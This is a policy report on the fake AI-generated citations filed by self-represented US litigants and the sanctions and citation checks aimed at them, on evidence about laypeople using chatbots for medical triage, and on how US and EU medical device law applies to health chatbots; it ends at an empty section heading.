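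### How often do amateurs have to pay?

Using Charlotin's database, Strom found that US judges had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented litigants by March 2026. More than half of the orders dated from December 2025 or later. A copy of the database from 23 April lists two more orders, both dated 9 April, for $4,999 and $3,178. That brings the total to at least 26, and it has probably grown since.

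eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* counted 412 US cases in the database in early March in which a self-represented party was solely responsible. Only about 6 percent of them had led to a monetary sanction. Among lawyers the share is about 27 percent, since Vaquill found a dollar penalty in 158 of 587 US lawyer entries by October 2026.

For the other cases, the April copy of the database lists the outcomes of 46 US decisions, dated 2 to 22 April, that involve a lawyer or a self-represented litigant. The table counts each decision once, under its most serious outcome.

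| Outcome | Self-represented (30) | Lawyers (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, fees or costs | 2 | 4 |
| Case dismissed | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer removed from the case | – | 1 |
| Brief struck | 2 | 0 |
| Order to explain, no penalty yet | 2 | 6 |
| Warning or admonishment | 14 | 4 |
| No penalty recorded | 8 | 1 |

Three weeks is a short period, and some of the lawyers who still had to explain themselves have probably paid since. But nearly three-quarters of the self-represented litigants got a warning or nothing. Dismissal may be easier to justify against them, because dismissing a lawyer's case punishes a client who may have done nothing wrong. Fabricated citations were the reason for at least one of the two dismissals, in an Oregon utility case.

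Leniency varies from court to court. New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on non-lawyers as of February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). In May, *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that three state appeals courts had responded to AI errors by self-represented parties with a dismissal, a fee award of thousands of dollars and a warning.

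Amateurs usually face little penalty for a first fake citation. That may be fair, but it means sanctions mostly affect what people do after a court has caught them. Sanctions could deter a first offence only if the litigant had heard of the penalty and knew the chatbot might be wrong.

### Does signing a certificate help?

Judges across the United States have issued more than 100 orders on AI to try to prevent problems before anyone files, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The orders range from bans to requirements that filers disclose their use of AI, and some apply specifically to people without lawyers. Soliman notes that courts have trouble verifying what litigants declare, and that certification rules have not stopped lawyers or people representing themselves from using AI tools in their filings.

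The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring both lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court decided not to adopt the rule. In at least one case it has penalized a lawyer without such a rule, imposing a $2,500 fine in February 2026.

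Florida went further in May 2026. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the state's Supreme Court required everyone who signs a court document to also promise that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement has applied to lawyers and unrepresented parties since 15 June, and penalties range from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal. Signers make the older promise about a document's general merits only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The citation promise has no such qualification, so an honest mistake still breaks the rule, though the judge can choose not to punish it.

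The new rule replaced differing local orders, and the court barred Florida's other courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Texas has proposed a similar promise for everyone who signs a filing, while the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify citations that would bind only lawyers. The day after Florida's decision, a federal judge there suggested amending Rule 11 to include a version of the Florida rule that would cover unrepresented parties (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion*). The federal committee on civil rules was due to consider the suggestion in October, according to *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (The Law Reporters).

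A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it nearly absurd that Florida had to tell lawyers in writing to cite real cases. The complaint is reasonable when applied to lawyers, but an amateur may not know that AI invents cases.

A certificate can deter people who know that chatbots invent court cases but might otherwise not bother to check. People who don't know will sign it believing it is true, so it can help them only if its wording warns them. A form with a warning that chatbots often invent cases, and a link to a free place to look them up, might do some good. Under Florida's rule, people make the promise automatically when they file, without a separate form and even if they have never read the rule. The promise does not mention AI. Some of the local orders that the rule replaced may have been better warnings, though Florida's courts can still warn people in other ways.

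Nobody seems to have measured whether certificates reduce fake citations. Someone could test this in Florida, where some judicial circuits required AI disclosures before June 2026 and others didn't. If the disclosures were working, fake citations should have become more common in the circuits that required them, relative to the others, once the requirements ended. There may be too few known cases in each circuit to tell.

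Courts could also put the warning in the guides they already give to people without lawyers. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite a New Jersey guide from December 2024 that does not mention AI. They want such guides to explain the risk and the penalties and, most importantly, to give people a way to check their citations.

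### Checking citations when they arrive

Software could check the citations in a brief when someone files it. That would protect people who had never heard of hallucinations, and it would work on their first filing.

Software needs only a database lookup to detect an invented case, or a real reference attached to the wrong case name, but it needs the court's opinion to detect other errors. To test AI models on both kinds, Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case decided, then gave several models search tools and asked them to find the errors. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5, which found the most, did on 390 held-back items.

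| Error | What the checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | Database lookup | Over 80% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | Database lookup | Over 80% |
| Quotation altered | Text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| Case does not support the point | Text, and an understanding of it | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | Text with official page numbers | 52.8% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the planted errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found only 63 percent of the errors, but about 76 percent of its flags were right. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in real use, because most real briefs have far fewer errors than these excerpts.

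Newer models should do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but some of the mistakes come from missing data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrongly flagged two-thirds. Many free copies of opinions also lack the official page numbers, which are often available only through commercial services such as Westlaw and Lexis. An amateur accused of inventing an obscure real case may be unable to afford the database that would prove the case exists.

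Demir tested whether models can recognise that none of the available cases supports a point, which is a harder part of the job. Each question was a passage from a court opinion with the judge's summary of another case removed. The model had to choose the right summary from a list or answer that none of them fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right summary with a similar one from a different case. Six text-generating models, mostly small or cheap ones, still chose a summary in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30 percent, but also answered "none" in 26 percent of the questions where the right summary was listed. Wrong citations fell by half when answers from the best text-generating model were accepted only if a second model, of Jev's type, agreed.

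Such errors are common in court. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed by one public tracker involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Simply checking that the authority exists would not catch that error.

Better chatbots would reduce the need for any of this, but progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model. The share of citations that were fake or mismatched fell from about 25 percent in the earliest versions to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors occurred independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 percent chance of at least one bad citation at the lower rate and a 74 percent chance at the higher one. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would make both chances somewhat lower. The experiment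 doesn't cover 2026 models, so Charlotin could still be right that better models explain this year's fall in cases.

### Checks compared with sanctions

Unlike a sanction, a check at filing works even if the litigant doesn't know about hallucinations or has no money to lose. It can also catch a fake case before the opponent and the judge spend time on it, and it keeps the case out of the record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both briefly added the full text of an invented opinion to their databases after the judge in the first famous fake-citation case attached it to his ruling in 2023.

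In the *National Law Review*, Walter (2026) proposes requiring filers to submit the cases they cite with their briefs, so that software can review them. That would help with the false alarms, because a filer who has the opinion can prove that it exists, but it would be harder on people who can't get a copy. Companies already sell screening tools to courts. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises one that flags citations it cannot verify and leaves the decision to staff. Staff should decide because, given the error rates, automatic rejection would turn away people whose citations were real.

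Screening is easiest when filings arrive electronically. The federal judiciary's rules committees have approved for public comment proposed changes on electronic filing by self-represented litigants (U.S. Courts, 2026).

Someone whose brief fails a citation check can get around it by asking the chatbot for different cases until they all exist, without checking whether any of them supports the argument. They can also delete the fake cases and keep the claims. Vaquill reports that lawyers in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, did this, and the judge called it a coverup. A check also wouldn't stop someone from overwhelming an opponent with motions that cite real cases, so courts would still need fee awards and filing restrictions for people like the plaintiff in the domain-name case.

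Canada has removed one obstacle that Americans face, because CanLII, a free database run by a non-profit, carries judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. In 2025 an Ontario human rights tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", as Liu and colleagues report. Free access makes it fairer to expect amateurs to check, but they still have to know that they should. In May 2026 a tribunal in British Columbia warned a self-represented party over two fabricated cases, according to Charlotin. Software could do the checking for amateurs, but CanLII did not allow AI agents to use its database when Liu and colleagues wrote.

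## What happens when people take medical advice from AI without a doctor?

In the largest experiment on the question, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical problem chose the right kind of care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own judgment. Outside experiments, hardly anyone tracks the results, and people who take bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

### How many people ask, and how many then stay home

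OpenAI says that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Independent surveys cover the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. The health policy research group KFF polled people on their use over the past year (KFF, 2026) and later on their monthly use (KFF, 2026). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults.

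| Source | Survey dates | What people said | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Used it for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Use it for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever use it for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

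The monthly figure was 17 percent in June 2024. AI is still seldom the first place people look for health information. In a survey by the polling company YouGov, 8 percent of Americans said they turn to AI first, compared with 24 percent for search engines and 22 percent for health professionals.

Many of the questions are harmless, such as what to eat or what a word in a lab report means. Using a chatbot to decide whether to get help is riskier. In the Pew survey, 25 percent of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15 percent said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

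In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said that in the past 30 days they had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults.

That projection seems inconsistent with the rest of the survey. It treats 14 million people as 14 percent of recent users, which implies about 100 million recent users. But West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates that the 25 percent who said they had ever used AI for health represent just over 66 million people, and 14 percent of those would be about 9 million. Most likely, the two questions were asked of different groups. The skipped-visit question has 2,407 answers, over 40 percent of the sample, so it may have included people who had only read the AI summaries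 in search results. By either estimate, millions of Americans say they skipped a visit in a single month.

Skipping a doctor's visit does harm only if the person needed it. Someone with a cold who stays home on a chatbot's advice saves a doctor's time, and 19 percent of the AI users Gallup surveyed said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. KFF found that 58 percent of people who used AI for physical health later saw a provider, and 42 percent of those who used it for mental health saw a mental health professional. Some of the people who did not see anyone had nothing that needed treating.

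Other users had trouble seeing a doctor at all. In KFF's first poll, 19 percent of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and 18 percent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38 percent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or a guess, which is the comparison the main experiment made.

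### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The possible causes included meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly.

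The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or what they already knew. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, then said what they would do and which medical conditions they had in mind. Each group produced 600 answers.

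The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The four groups were about equally good at choosing the right course of action. Overall, people chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

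Knowing what to do matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the condition, because someone with a bleed around the brain can call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong. The chatbots had no detectable effect on how well people decided what to do. In a summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off not using chatbots. Their data support that claim for naming conditions, but not for deciding what to do.

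### Where the exchange failed

Information was lost twice, first on the way to the model and then on the way back.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

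The first loss came mostly from people leaving things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model towards a narrow answer. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

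The models made mistakes too. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

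The second loss, between the chatbot's suggestions and people's final answers, was larger. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, but people left it out of their final answers about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

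That is a poor sign for any safeguard that relies on users to judge the answer themselves. In KFF's May poll, 56 percent of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, as were 69 percent of people who use AI for health at least monthly. When asked to justify a choice, one participant in the experiment said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The experiment had no group that talked to a doctor, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from the chatbots and how much from people describing an illness they had only read about. A doctor on the telephone would also have heard incomplete stories from these participants, and some of them would have ignored the advice. The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse.

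### Would newer models do better?

The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

The researchers scored each model on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it succeeded. When AI systems played the patients instead, they named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

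AI companies mostly report tests that don't involve real patients. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's June 2026 statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default model in ChatGPT, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations. People who don't pay will probably get better answers as a result. But GPT-4o was already right about the conditions 94.7 percent of the time when it had all the details, so the main room for improvement was in the conversation between the model and the user, not in the model's medical knowledge.

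Dedicated health products might help with the conversation. In July 2026 OpenAI opened a health section of ChatGPT to adults in the United States. Users can connect medical records and data from Apple's health app, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A model that can see someone's prescriptions and past diagnoses no longer depends on the person to mention them. But records won't include a headache that began an hour ago, so the model still has to ask about new symptoms.

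*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports how an early version of the product handled 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 52 percent of the emergency cases, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary. For a dangerous complication of diabetes, for instance, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. The test used written cases, so it did not measure how the product performs when patients leave out symptoms. The product has also changed since then, and the result may not hold for the current version.

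Repeating the 2024 trial with current models would settle the matter, with one group using a health product and another speaking to a nurse or doctor by telephone. The control group would need more thought this time, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people who "just search" are often using AI as well.

### Where AI helps

The 2024 trial also contains evidence in AI's favour. Working alone, the models chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the participants. GPT-4o alone reached 64.7 percent. If participants had pasted in the whole scenario and followed GPT-4o's advice, they would have comfortably beaten the control group. A few managed the conversation well and steered the model away from its mistakes. Better design could make the models' knowledge easier to use.

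Users are mostly satisfied. Of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47 percent called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5 percent called it unhelpful. In the Gallup survey, 22 percent said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 46 percent said it had made them more confident in talking to a provider. If even a small share of the 22 percent are right and their illness was serious, the benefit is large. But people can't easily tell whether they would have found the problem anyway, and someone a chatbot wrongly reassured last month may still think it was helpful.

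Some individuals have also succeeded. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 story in the British newspaper the *Independent* about a boy with chronic pain whom ChatGPT diagnosed after 17 doctors had failed to find the cause. His mother typed in his symptoms and the notes from his scans, and a neurosurgeon later confirmed the diagnosis of tethered cord syndrome, a spinal condition. Her success fits the pattern of the trial, because she gave the model nearly all the information she had and then took its answer to a doctor.

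### Documented harms

In the best-known case, a 60-year-old man developed bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in a journal of the American College of Physicians, reports that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months.

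Bromide builds up in the body and affects the brain. The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and told the staff he took no supplements. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate. When he tried to leave, the hospital held him as a psychiatric patient. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre. The normal upper limit is about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital.

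The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they do not know exactly what he asked. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have seen an answer about cleaning products and applied it to food. He had studied nutrition at college but had no licence or professional duty to anyone.

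*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a second case, in which a patient relied on ChatGPT to assess his symptoms and was wrongly reassured. He had suffered a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that often comes before a full stroke, and the delay in treatment put his life at risk.

A third account is so far only an allegation. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). He says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT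 Health Advice*). He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

Case reports like the first two show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how often, because doctors write up unusual or instructive cases and nobody counts the conversations that ended well. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users came to serious harm each week, that would be 300 people a week, or over 15,000 a year. Most would look like ordinary patients who came in late, and their doctors would have no reason to ask about a chatbot. A handful of published cases is consistent with that rate, and also with one a thousand times lower.

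A case report cannot show what would have happened without AI. People poisoned themselves by following advice from books and internet forums long before chatbots existed, and a man determined to give up chloride might have found bromide some other way.

Surveys can give a rate, but they measure what users believe about the advice rather than whether it harmed them. Eleven percent of recent users told Gallup that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Because these users had noticed the problem, they were probably the least likely to be harmed by it. Some may also have mistakenly rejected sound advice.

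### Do doctors make fewer mistakes with AI?

No public count covers both clinicians' and patients' errors with AI, so medicine has no equivalent of the ratio between lawyers and self-represented litigants. When a doctor follows a bad suggestion from an AI program, the mistake may appear in a hospital's incident reports or a malpractice claim, although the record may not mention AI. There is usually no record when a patient does the same at home. A comparison of known cases would therefore mostly reflect differences in record-keeping.

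Even a complete count of harms would be hard to interpret. Doctors treat sicker people and can prescribe dangerous drugs, so each of their errors may do more damage. Patients ask many more trivial questions. A fair comparison between the two groups would need the rate of harm for similar problems.

Bean and colleagues cite three experiments that offer some indirect evidence. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone beat both groups. In the third, a randomized trial published in 2024, access to a language model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. Professionals, too, often reject good suggestions or accept bad ones.

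So medical training does not seem to teach people to use AI well, but it helps in other ways. Doctors start with more knowledge, so if the AI doesn't help, the patient still gets a doctor's ordinary judgment, while a layperson is left with a guess. Doctors also know which symptoms to ask about, and can examine the patient and order tests. A doctor would have caught the bromide case much earlier, since few would have let a patient eat bromide for three months.

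### The user is usually the victim

Punishment is a poor way to stop people from using AI in ways that harm themselves. A fine works by making people bear consequences they would otherwise leave to others. That can give a litigant a reason to check his citations, but the man who ate bromide already stood to lose his health. He thought he was improving his diet, so a penalty for doing it badly would not have deterred him.

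Punishment could also make things worse, because patients who feared a penalty would have a reason to keep quiet, and treatment often depends on what they say. The man's doctors worked out the cause of his illness partly because he eventually told them what he had been eating.

Part of the burden falls on other people, such as insurers, taxpayers and the patients waiting behind someone in an emergency department. Over-cautious chatbots could add to it by sending healthy people to hospital. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign of this in 2024, but recommend watching for it as use grows.

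The clearest exception is advice about someone else. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about another person's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. A mother who asks about her child's fever, or a son who manages his father's pills, can injure someone who never saw the chatbot's answer. Not checking the answer is careless, and a penalty could in principle give them a reason to check it. But most of them already care a great deal about getting it right, and a penalty would not help them tell a good answer from a bad one.

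## Which health rules apply when no clinician is involved?

Very few health rules apply when no clinician is involved. In the United States, someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms is not protected by the duties that bind doctors and hospitals, and usually not by the health privacy law that binds them either. Medical device law could fill the gap, because as written it is stricter on software that advises patients than on software that advises doctors. But whether it applies depends on what the maker intends the software to do, and OpenAI, for example, says its health product is not for diagnosis.

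### One question, two routes

Suppose a woman's chest has felt tight for an hour and she wants to know whether to go to the emergency department.

She might phone her doctor, who puts her symptoms into an AI program before answering. The doctor owes her the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would do in the same circumstances. For chest pain, that usually means asking about her history and, unless a heart attack is very unlikely, sending her for a heart tracing and a blood test. If the doctor tells her to rest because the program suggested it, and she has a heart attack, she or her family can sue for malpractice. They can also complain to the state medical board, although boards often act only on serious or repeated negligence.

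If the doctor works for a hospital, its policies may also limit which AI programs the doctor can use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal checking of AI tools, but that it is still unclear who must make sure a tool keeps working well after a hospital adopts it. In October 2026, healthcare providers were lobbying for technology companies to take more responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

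The woman might ask a chatbot instead. Nobody in that exchange has a medical licence, so the board has nobody to discipline, and no hospital has checked the chatbot for her. Courts have not settled whether the company owes her a duty like a doctor's. If the chatbot sends her to hospital, the usual professional duties apply once she arrives, and federal law requires nearly every emergency department to examine her even if she can't pay. Those duties never begin if the chatbot wrongly persuades her to stay at home, which is the most dangerous mistake it can make here.

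### The exemption for doctors' software

Device law binds the maker of a product, so it could in principle protect her on either route. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the statutory definition covers software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some "clinical decision support" software, which helps professionals decide what to do for a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

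1. It does not process medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Congress exempted this software because a licensed professional can check its advice before it reaches the patient. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion, and the FDA says it meets the definition of a device.

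The FDA also does not apply the exemption to urgent decisions, such as those about chest pain, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind an automated suggestion, and people rely more on such suggestions under time pressure. The guidance includes several examples similar to the woman's question.

| Software | Whom it advises | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Professionals | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
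| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Professionals | Device |
| Flags a possible heart attack from heart-tracing reports and blood tests | Professionals | Device |
| Calculates a diabetic's insulin dose | Patients | Device |

A program built to tell doctors whether chest pain is an emergency would therefore also be a device. A doctor's involvement adds the doctor's own duties, which apply whether or not the program has FDA clearance.

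The rules on software for patients are looser in practice than they appear, because the FDA can choose not to enforce them. An older policy on medical apps, which the guidance leaves in place, lists functions for which the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. These include questionnaires that use a person's symptoms to recommend what type of health facility to visit. Such a questionnaire may meet the legal definition of a medical device, but its maker can usually sell it without asking the FDA first.

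The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, and Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. It relaxed the treatment of software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it changed little for patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

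### Could a chatbot count as a wellness product?

Congress also exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) adds that the agency will not examine low-risk products intended only for wellness, even if they are technically devices. An app can, for example, track sleep or teach breathing exercises that "may help living well with" migraine.

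Medical advice about chest pain does not fit within the limits on wellness products. A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment in that message. It also may not include alerts that recommend specific clinical action. An app designed to answer "this could be a heart attack, call an ambulance" would break these limits, although that may be the safest answer. An app that stayed within them could only suggest that the user might want to see a professional.

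So neither exemption covers software made to tell patients whether their chest pain is an emergency. A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside device law only if its maker does not intend it for that use.

### What the maker intends

*Intended use* means the purpose for which the maker offers a product, judged by outward evidence. A kitchen scale doesn't become a medical device just because someone weighs pills on it. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the health section of its chatbot, it said the product supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

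A disclaimer does not settle whether a health chatbot is a medical device. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health already meets the definition. The FDA can infer intent from a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its use. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot medical questions, and ChatGPT Health works with their health records. Martin and Peile argue that if the product lacks guardrails against diagnosis, that is also a design choice. One diagnostic function would be enough to meet the definition, even if the rest of the product only explained test results or gave exercise tips.

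The argument is stronger for a health product that asks for medical records than for an ordinary chat window designed equally for every subject. The point about guardrails is its weakest part, because a company can fail to block a use without intending it, and search engines don't block questions about symptoms either. The company's knowledge of how people use its product is a bigger problem for the company. Since 2021, the FDA's regulation has said that a firm does not intend a new use for an authorised device merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way, but this protection does not extend to an unauthorised product that patients use by themselves.

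For now the dispute makes no difference to consumer chatbots, which the FDA does not oversee in practice. The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none that use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes an apparent exception in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the decisions, which may be why the department did not count it.

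The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 but did not say which chatbot functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls that question a threshold issue and says formal policy could be months or years away. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

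According to Innolitics, the paper rates the risk of software by how strongly it directs the user and how bad a wrong answer could be. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the score, and software for patients may score higher because patients can't check the answer. None of this applies to a chatbot that is not a medical device, so the same sentence about chest pain could come from high-risk medical software at one company and an unregulated chatbot at another.

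### Intended purpose in Europe

European law uses a similar test, called *intended purpose*, but relies more on what the manufacturer says. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), decided under an earlier law, concerned a system that records electrical activity in the brain, which its maker said was not for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a product is not a medical device unless the manufacturer intends a medical purpose. A chatbot company with a careful disclaimer may therefore face less legal risk in the EU than in the United States, where regulators can more readily consider evidence beyond the label.

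For doctors' software, by contrast, EU rules are broader than American ones. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption, so a program that uses a patient's data to support diagnosis or prescribing can be a medical device even if a doctor reviews every suggestion.

Britain's rules also start from a product's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) calls this a core principle of device regulation. According to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the agency held a workshop in February 2026 on how to define and validate the purpose of AI devices. Both are hard to do for a product that people can use to discuss anything, and a tighter definition would still do little about a company that claims no medical purpose.

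### Who protects the medical record?

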